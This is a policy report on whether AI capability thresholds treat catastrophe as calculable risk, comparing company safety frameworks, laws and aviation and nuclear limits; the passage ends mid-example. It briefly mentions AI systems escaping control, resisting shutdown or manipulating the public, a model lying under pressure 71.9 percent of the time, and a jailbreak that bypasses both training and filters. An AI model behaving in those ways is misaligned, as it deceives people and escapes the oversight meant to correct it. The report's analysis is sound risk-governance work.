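# Do capability thresholds treat AI catastrophe as a calculable risk?

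## Thresholds and the kinds of incomplete knowledge

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which its developer must apply stronger safeguards. For instance, a developer might decide that a model needs tighter security if it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, called frontier models, began publishing capability thresholds in 2023. Lawmakers have also adopted thresholds, at first based on the computing power used to train a model. Both are concerned with large-scale dangers such as biological attacks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control.

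Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk, which they can do because they can list most of what might go wrong and estimate how often it will. Critics say that capability thresholds apply this approach to a danger it does not suit, since experts on AI catastrophe disagree about the odds, the outcomes and even how to frame the question. Some defenders answer that analysts can estimate the risk. Others regard thresholds as placeholders until something better is available, or as a precaution that does not require precise odds.

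The argument combines two sets of ideas that developed separately. The first comes from recent AI policy and concerns what a threshold measures. The second, from economics and the study of risk, is about a century old and concerns what people can know about a danger in advance.

### What the thresholds measure

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which they would deem severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could choose what to base a threshold on, such as a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place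 or the setting in which people use the model.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds:

- A **compute threshold** is a limit on the number of operations used in training, above which legal or policy duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- A **capability threshold** is a described level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.
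- A **risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept.

"Risk" here means likelihood combined with severity, most simply by multiplying them. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 people gives an expected toll of half a death a year, and so does a 1-in-2 yearly chance of an accident that kills one. Plenty of people would refuse to treat those two accidents alike, even though the product is the same. When regulators limit deaths, they more often set several pairs of values, with the acceptable frequency depending on the number killed. Other risk thresholds cover one kind of event. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI counterpart, under which a model must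 not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

That last kind of limit addresses harm directly, but the other two are easier to measure. A developer can count training operations and even forecast them before training starts. Testing for a capability takes more work. Estimating risk requires a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm and attaches an estimate to each step. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged the resulting estimates still highly unreliable. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a worse one. More computing power in training has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither relationship is exact. For example, a model that could help design a toxin adds little danger if nobody who wants a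 toxin can get access to it, or if society has prepared well for the attack.

They therefore give each threshold a different role. Compute is a first filter for finding models that need a closer look, and capability is the main trigger for safeguards. Ideally, risk thresholds would be decisive, but for now they should only help a company set its capability thresholds, alongside other considerations.

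Company documents do not always keep these labels apart. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model can do and gave no likelihood or severity of harm. The two are easy to confuse because a capability threshold is meant to limit risk, even though it does not include a probability. Two companies could adopt the same capability threshold, one after working through a risk model with numbers at every step and the other because the capability looked alarming. Whether the threshold treats catastrophe as calculable depends on how the company arrived at it and what the company thinks it guarantees, and neither may be clear from the wording alone.

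### Knight's distinction

The American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of the difference between dangers with known odds and those without. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses earn profits, and part of his answer depended on which hazards a business can price in advance. A champagne producer who knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages, and passes it on to the customer. Fire losses work the same way once enough owners pool them. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can estimate fairly well how many will.

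A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory works through the figures as well as he can and estimates how the expansion will turn out. He may even have a view of how likely that estimate is to be right. But he has no large group of similar decisions to check it against, because his situation is close to unique. Knight proposed reserving the word "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones.

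Probabilities can come from arithmetic or from past records. Arithmetic alone gives a one-in-six chance for each face of a fair die. The probability of a fire can come only from past records, which are useful to the extent that the buildings in them resemble the building in question. The manufacturer's estimate rests on neither arithmetic nor records. He can write it as a fraction like the other two, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of such a number as an objective probability.

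Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He accepted that nothing is wholly unique and that someone who defined similarity loosely enough could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. His larger concession was that a person facing a single decision behaves the same way under measurable risk as under unmeasurable uncertainty, forming a view of the odds and acting on it.

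Later theorists built on something like that concession. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on decision making, explains that the theory of subjective expected utility lets people supply their own probabilities where objective ones may be missing. They multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. On this view, a person can always calculate. The disagreement with Knight is then more about the evidence for a number than about whether one exists. An insurer with the wrong fire rate will see the mistake in its accounts within a few years, but a manufacturer who gave his new factory a 70 percent chance of success and then watched it fail has learned very little about whether 70 was the right figure.

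### Stirling's matrix

A risk calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Knight's distinction mainly concerns the probabilities. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, considers both outcomes and probabilities in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), using a grid with four cells.

| | Outcomes well known | Outcomes poorly known or in dispute |
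|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well known** | **Risk:** road accidents | **Ambiguity:** genetically modified food |
| **Likelihoods poorly known** | **Uncertainty:** a nuclear meltdown | **Ignorance:** the ozone hole, before anyone suspected it |

A 2011 column by Stirling and Alister Scott, The New Dawn's *Risky Advice*, gives routine transport safety, established consumer products and familiar diseases as examples of the *risk* cell. In each case, people have a long record of similar events and good reason to expect the pattern to continue.

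*Uncertainty* keeps Knight's meaning: people can describe what might happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is. Estimates of nuclear accidents show how wrong a confident probability can be. According to Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, the models that regulators used for many years put the chance of a large radioactive release at less than one in a million per reactor per year. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the record implied a chance higher than one in 4,000, or a major release about every ten years across the world's roughly 400 reactors. The second figure also calls for caution, because three of the four meltdowns happened at one plant after one tsunami and so were not independent, and future reactors may differ from those of 1986. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of 250, and even a thin record is enough to cast doubt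 on the first.

*Ambiguity* concerns the outcomes. Farmers already grow genetically modified crops and people already eat them, so the probability of that is not in question. People dispute whether the crops leave the world better or worse off, in what respects, and compared with which alternative. Stirling pointed out in *Nature* in 2010 that "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" are different questions for a regulator to ask. The same laboratory results could show that a new pesticide is unsafe but no worse than those already in use. Two experts who start from different questions can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either getting a fact wrong.

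*Ignorance* means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer seemed inert and harmless when they came into use. The people who assessed them assigned no odds to ozone loss at all, because they had not considered the mechanism. Mad cow disease similarly surprised officials, because it spread by routes that they were slow to recognise as possible.

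Stirling calls the grid a heuristic and says that the four conditions typically occur together. He places nuclear power in more than one cell, treating how often reactors melt down as a matter of uncertainty and whether a country is better off with reactors as a matter of ambiguity. The right-hand column also combines two different problems, since under ambiguity people disagree about outcomes they can all see, while under ignorance they have missed some outcomes. Because the cells describe what people know, an issue can move between them. Ozone loss left the ignorance cell once scientists understood the chemistry. Stirling goes on to use the grid to argue against reducing expert advice to a single number, but a reader can accept the grid without accepting that argument.

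The names are confusing because in ordinary speech "uncertainty" covers all four cells. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, uses "strict uncertainty" when people know the outcomes but not the probabilities. From here on, this report uses that clearer label for the lower-left cell and "calculable risk" for the upper-left.

"Ambiguity" is worse, because specialists use it for incompatible things. In decision theory it means that nobody knows the objective probability of an outcome, which the grid calls strict uncertainty. Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, equate it with uncertainty "in the Knightian sense". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a scheme from medicine that likewise uses the word for doubt about the probabilities. Some papers on AI apply it to events that nobody has imagined, and some company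 documents apply it to inconclusive test results. Here it will always mean disagreement between defensible viewpoints about how to frame a danger, what counts as harm and what is tolerable. As a rough check, a disagreement is ambiguity in this sense if it would probably persist even if everyone had the same complete data.

### Matching the strategy to the danger

Sorting dangers in this way matters most if different kinds call for different treatment. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit that advises policy makers, based its guidance on that idea. A team led by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn wrote the original framework in 2005. The revised introduction, IRGC (2017), describes four types of risk, each with its own strategy and each involving a wider group of people than the one before.

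| Type | What makes it hard | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Very little | Routine: pass a law or apply an existing rule | Regulators and industry experts |
| **Complex** | Causes are hard to identify and quantify | Risk-based: rely on scientific models and build robust systems | Outside scientists as well |
| **Uncertain** | Data are missing, unclear or poor | Precaution and resilience: avoid irreversible steps and prepare to recover | Affected groups as well |
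| **Ambiguous** | People see the danger from divergent perspectives | Discourse: bring the parties together to work through their differences | Civil society as well |

Car accidents are a simple risk in this scheme. The benefit of seat belts was clear enough that governments made them compulsory with little argument over the rule's purpose. A large electricity grid is complex because a fault in one place can spread to hospitals and railways by routes that are hard to trace. Research and modelling can normally help engineers trace these routes, and engineers can also make the system robust to stresses that nobody fully anticipated.

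For uncertain risks, the IRGC instead recommends precaution, which means keeping critical decisions reversible and limiting exposure to the source of the danger. If someone proposes to release a new organism into the open before anyone has fully assessed its effects, better modelling may not come in time. The IRGC also recommends resilience, the ability of a system to keep or recover its basic functions after a shock. Resilience also helps with some of what Stirling calls ignorance, a category the IRGC does not list separately. For example, a hospital with spare capacity can cope with some emergencies that nobody predicted.

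The IRGC's main example of ambiguity is genetically modified crops, which Stirling also uses as an example. European industry promoted the benefits, much of the public feared the consequences, and people distrusted the safety evidence because it came from the companies. Scientific approval did not end the dispute, and in 2015 a European directive let member states restrict or prohibit crops that the European Food Safety Authority had authorised. For such cases, the IRGC recommends discussion among everyone with a stake, in the hope of reaching tolerance first and reconciliation later. Its definition of ambiguity is somewhat wider than Stirling's because it includes differing views of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

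The IRGC says that most risks combine several of these characteristics and that the mix can shift over time, so it recommends handling each risk according to whichever characteristic dominates. It also counts a mismatch between a risk and how it is handled as a failure of governance. Officials can waste effort by consulting everyone about a trivial risk, which may end in paralysis. Or they can leave an ambiguous risk to a small circle of experts and shut out people whose disagreement is part of what makes it ambiguous.

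## What company frameworks and laws actually specify

AI thresholds contain many numbers, which can describe computing power, test scores, the size of a disaster or the chance that one will happen. Only the last of these is a probability, so how far thresholds treat catastrophe as a calculable risk depends partly on which numbers they contain.

Companies first took on a shared duty to set thresholds in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each company had to explain how it had chosen its thresholds and monitor how close its models were to them. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model at all. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The commitments did not require numerical thresholds, and companies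 mostly responded with descriptions of dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, provided the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Two careful testers could watch the same graduate work with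 the same model and disagree about whether the model had helped significantly, even though the danger is easy to picture.

The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of rare specialists, whose expertise is now the main thing such a team would struggle to get. Anthropic gives rough magnitudes in footnotes: there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, the team might have millions of dollars, and the harm would be comparable to Covid-19 or worse. These figures make the scenario more definite but don't estimate how likely it is.

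Anthropic's most numerical threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain.

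Anthropic must also work out how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which is harder than the arithmetic. It compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. In the same update, it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

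Crossing one of these thresholds does not trigger a fixed list of controls. Anthropic sets out the protections it plans to apply itself, and separately recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not promise to follow its recommendations if competitors ignore them. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that its regular Risk Reports "quantify risk". The policy itself requires an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, an overall assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk, but it does not require a probability or set a maximum.

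OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches firmer consequences to its thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

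That comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. A baseline from 2021 keeps the threshold from rising as better AI tools spread. But OpenAI uses a more recent baseline elsewhere in the framework. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

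One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to make a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold for much the same danger at a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies measure progress differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but neither derives its figure from an estimate of how much harm the faster pace would cause.

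OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet the upper two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are almost word for word the same in both documents. The two are consistent, because a threshold strict enough to prevent fifty deaths would also help to prevent thousands. But if OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from an amount of harm and a tolerable chance of it, cutting the financial figure more than a hundredfold should have changed them.

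In the newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It will not deploy a model if the remaining risk, after allowing for safety margins, exceeds "acceptable levels". It gives no figure for the acceptable level or the margins. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with scores chosen in advance, then makes a "holistic judgment" that also accounts for the quality of the tests and other evidence. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* again.

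Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, as levels at which models without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a level, the company's analysts identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm, then determine the minimum abilities it would need. The September 2025 version defined the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as help to actors with low or medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected harm" implies a risk calculation, but the company supplied neither the losses nor the probabilities.

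Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels, because it should then be unable to contribute substantially to a severe outcome. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models already offer, and how often similar harms have occurred and how bad they were. An insurer would also use past frequency, but almost no biological attacks aided by an AI model are on record. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

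### Thresholds based on test scores

A few developers have used scores on published tests instead. Magic, a start-up that builds AI programmers, said in its 2024 policy that it would begin a full programme of tests for dangerous capabilities if one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Larger companies' models passed 50 percent within about a year, so the threshold is no longer a useful warning of danger, whether or not Magic has formally withdrawn it.

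xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a test score to decide whether it could release a model at all. Its 2025 framework relied on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two. The post objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and does great damage. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, as the same post reports. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

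xAI has since removed the limit. Its December 2025 framework still named one benchmark, WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge (xAI, 2025). The version that took effect in June 2026 refers to benchmarks in general, but it names none in its account of risk assessment and gives no passing score (xAI, 2026). Instead, the company promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains an identical sentence and follows it with descriptions of OpenAI's tiers, while xAI follows it with a promise to weigh all the available evidence.

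xAI gave up something that outsiders could check, which is a real loss. Even so, a dishonesty rate of 49 percent would have revealed very little about the chance of a catastrophe. To get from the score to that chance, someone would need a risk model, and xAI's number was not the product of one.

### Thresholds in law

Company frameworks preceded most of the legislation. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

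Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines which models come under scrutiny by default. The Act defines systemic risk qualitatively, as a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale and that arises from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

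A 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to requiring a calculation. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can give a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, but they can also use a verbal rating such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". They must then explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The usual method is a set of measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, with a safety margin. Developers choose the tiers, and the code sets no maximum probability.

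This flexibility helps explain an apparent inconsistency in xAI's latest framework, which draws on the code. The company commits to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it finds it "difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities" of particular loss-of-control scenarios. These positions are consistent only if a rough or verbal estimate is enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more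 than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act went further when legislators passed it in June 2025. It prohibited the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, with the same compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect in January 2027.

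The figures for deaths and dollars set thresholds for severity but not for probability. If one developer believes its model has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another puts the chance for its own model at 1 in 100,000, both incidents are large enough to count under California's definition. Whether either risk is "material" is open to interpretation, and the statute sets no maximum acceptable probability. Anthropic's own policy instead uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as an example. The company deals with the statutory figures in separate compliance documents.

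### Limits on probability in aviation and nuclear power

The American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, comes from the regulator's guidance. The regulations require only that such failures be "extremely improbable", a phrase no more precise than Anthropic's "significantly help".

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour partly from accident records. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this severity and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. European guidance calls the figure of one hundred arbitrary. The method does not cover software, because programming errors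 do not occur at random as failures of worn parts do. Engineers assign no probability to these errors and instead follow stricter development standards where an error would do more damage. AI companies do something similar with capability thresholds.

Britain's nuclear regulator wants the yearly risk of death from an accident at a nuclear site to be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for a person living nearby, and it aims for 1 in 1,000,000. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The regulator uses these figures as targets when judging a safety case, not as strict legal limits.

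An accident that kills 100 people is similar in scale to California's threshold of 50 deaths. The British regulator states how often it would tolerate such an accident, while California's law only requires developers to take it into account. People can compare a stated frequency with what happens, even though it may turn out to be badly wrong, as the reactor estimates that Stirling criticised were.

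### What has a number and what does not

The table sorts these provisions by what they put a number on. A dash means that there is no figure.

| | Compute | Model ability or test score | Size of harm | Probability of harm | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | – | – | – | – | Where to set thresholds and how to define them |
| **Anthropic** | – | Doubled pace of AI progress; cost within a factor of five | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse, for new weapons | – | What counts as significant help or a strong argument |
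| **OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*** | – | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | – | What counts as meaningful help; whether safeguards suffice |
| **OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*** | As in the laws it implements | – | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Company makes estimates; no stated limit | The acceptable level and the safety margin |
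| **Google DeepMind** | – | Minimum abilities for each path to harm, without a common score | – | – | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Magic (2024)** | – | 50 percent on LiveCodeBench | – | – | What the further tests show |
| **xAI (2026)** | – | –; earlier limit of 50 percent on MASK dropped | – | Company makes estimates; no stated limit | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| **EU AI Act and code** | 10²⁵ operations | – | – | Estimate required, in figures or words; no limit | Tiers, margins and acceptance |
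| **California and New York** | 10²⁶ operations | – | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | – | Whether a risk is "material"; the developer's thresholds |
| **US aviation** | – | – | Loss of safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour | Which failures to analyse; software errors |
| **UK nuclear power** | – | – | One death; 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year; 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 a year | Whether further safety measures are worth their cost |

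The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February assessment by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers' frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk threshold. None of the frameworks that the four larger companies have published or revised since then states the highest probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

The thresholds in the documents now in force are therefore quantitative only in the sense that they contain numbers. A developer can count training operations or score a test without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Critics who call these thresholds quantitative are wrong if they mean that developers calculate the probability of a catastrophe and compare it with a permitted maximum, as a nuclear operator does.

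The charge is stronger against the step from capability to risk. When Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable because it has reached none of the critical levels, or OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a danger, the company is making a claim about likelihood without giving a figure. That claim holds only if the company has thought of most of the ways a catastrophe could happen and is roughly right about how likely the remaining ones are. Developers also use terms such as "residual risk" and "safety margin" for these decisions, which in aviation and nuclear power usually rest on calculations. Because there is no published calculation to fault, critics have to show that developers rely on knowledge of outcomes and odds that they do not have.

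## The charge that AI catastrophe is put in the wrong class

The misclassification charge is the claim that thresholds handle AI catastrophe as calculable risk when it belongs to another class. Since developers publish no calculation for a critic to check, the charge has to concern what thresholds take for granted. It is most convincing when set out like this:

1. A threshold regime is sound only if people can list the main ways a catastrophe could happen, use some proxy to measure how close a model is to causing one, and compare the result with a limit.
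2. AI catastrophe does not meet those conditions.
3. People who manage a danger with methods designed for another class of danger make predictable errors.

It follows that threshold regimes are unsound and should be abandoned, or at least that they are incomplete and only need something added.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports premise 1. It argues that when capability stands in for risk, it is hard to work out how strong a safeguard needs to be, because the threshold leaves out circumstances such as how many people are trying to cause the harm. For example, a developer may know that its model could help someone make a pathogen but have no idea how many people would try. It then cannot tell whether blocking 90 percent of dangerous requests is enough or whether it needs to block 99.9 percent.

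The companies' thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also notes. Such thresholds can still satisfy premise 1, which requires only a list, a proxy and a limit. In Google DeepMind's framework, the critical capability levels are both the list and the limits, and the company's tests are the proxy.

Premises 2 and 3 draw mostly on an older literature about chemicals, power stations and genetically modified crops. Most of it is not about AI thresholds, so applying its arguments to AI is an inference.

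There are also two separate reasons to accept premise 2. One is missing knowledge, either of the odds (strict uncertainty) or of the outcomes themselves (ignorance). The other is contested framing (ambiguity). Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) distinguish these problems in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, a paper on synthetic biology. They also report the view of Bayesian statisticians that subjective probabilities are the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. Even if that is right, subjective probabilities don't resolve contested framing. Two people could agree that a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic and still disagree about whether a company may impose that chance on everyone else.

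### Missing knowledge

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that risk analysts tend to treat decisions about new technology like roulette, although they are more like entering an unmapped jungle. A gambler at a roulette table can work out the odds of every result. An explorer knows that the jungle contains tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and there may also be dangerous species that nobody has ever seen. Hansson called the mistake of treating such decisions like roulette the "tuxedo syndrome", after the way people dress for a casino, and later the "tuxedo fallacy".

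Part of Hansson's case concerns how analysts estimate the chance of an accident when too few have happened to calculate it from past records. They trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities along each chain. Suppose an accident happens only if two safety valves fail in the same year, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 in 250,000. But if the same careless crew maintains both valves, or the same heat disables them, the chance could be close to 1 in 500. Analysts cannot find every such connection or think of every chain. Hansson still considers the exercise worthwhile because it exposes weak points in a system, but he rejects the idea that adding up the known chains gives the total risk.

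AI risk models also combine estimates along a chain and can go wrong in the way Hansson described, though he was not writing about them. For example, a trick that gets past an AI system's training to refuse dangerous requests might also get past the filter meant to catch what the training misses.

Van den Berg (2026), in *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*, finds that risk management works best for dangers that are more like roulette than the jungle, with few variables, plenty of good data, realistic simulations and little scope for people to change the outcome deliberately. Aviation does well on all four. For example, a public database has recorded airliner incidents since 1919, and pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. Terrorism does badly, partly because an attacker who sees boulders in front of one building can pick another building or another method.

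Van den Berg's subject is cybersecurity, and she mentions the EU's AI Act only as an example of risk-based law. By her criteria, though, frontier AI looks closer to terrorism than to aviation. Its track record is short, people use the models for almost everything, and those who misuse them adapt to the safeguards. AI fits her simulation criterion better, since a developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it, but simulating how the rest of the world will respond is much harder.

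Her earthquake example shows how this argument can go too far. She counts earthquakes among the events that risk management cannot handle, because nobody can say when or where the next one will strike. But seismologists estimate how often strong shaking will occur in a region, and engineers design buildings accordingly. An event can have a usable probability even if nobody can predict when it will happen. Critics therefore need to show that there is no good basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a stronger claim than that it would come as a surprise.

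*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) makes the argument about AI directly, using the work of Julia Black, a scholar of regulation. Multiplying probability by impact works when analysts can identify a comprehensive set of outcomes. Fry argues that frontier AI presents "unknown unknowns", harms that people may be unable to conceive of and whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Calling these harms risks suggests a degree of control over the future that regulators do not have.

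Fry's examples are all harms that people have already thought of, so they belong under strict uncertainty rather than ignorance. They include AI systems that resist being shut down or manipulate the public, and ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity, which it failed to do. Company thresholds already cover some of these harms. The case for ignorance has to rest on the possibility of harms that nobody has listed, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats as a defining feature of frontier AI. Fry also mainly criticizes the AI Act's sorting of uses into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, so applying the criticism to capability thresholds requires another inference, though a fairly small one.

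A more general difficulty with the charge is that hardly anything belongs neatly in the calculable class. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the only clear cases of known probability are idealised ones involving fair dice and coins, and anyone who treats a real decision as a case of risk has chosen to simplify it. Aviation regulators simplify too when they assume that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. The charge about AI therefore depends on how much the simplification leaves out, which is a matter of degree and harder to prove than the word "misclassification" suggests.

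### Contested framing

Stirling objects to experts reducing incomplete knowledge to a single measured risk and presenting it to policy makers as a definitive answer. His main evidence is a set of 63 studies that put a price on the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Governments wanted to know which technology did the least damage. The field was one of the most mature in risk assessment, yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Many of the studies gave either a tiny range of uncertainty or none at all, so anyone who read only one of them could have thought the matter almost settled.

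Poor data and differences in framing could each explain some of this spread. For example, a study that includes deaths among coal miners will be less favourable to coal than one that counts only people living near the power station. In his later paper on precaution, Stirling points out that analysts have to make value judgements whenever they weigh one form of harm against another. We cannot tell from the spread alone how much each explanation contributes. The spread may also look worse than it is, because some of the 63 studies were presumably better than others, even if all had passed peer review. Still, these researchers could measure real power stations. AI catastrophe has never happened, so it would be surprising if estimates of it agreed more closely for good reasons.

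Stirling also appeals to social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. He argues that Nobel-winning work in this field shows that when people disagree about framing, science cannot be guaranteed to lead to a single policy. The best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

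A simpler problem, known since the eighteenth century, gives the flavour. Suppose three advisers are deciding what to do with a powerful AI model:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser who values wide access** | Open release | Restricted release | No release |
| **Adviser who fears misuse** | Restricted release | No release | Open release |
| **Adviser who fears concentrated power** | No release | Open release | Restricted release |

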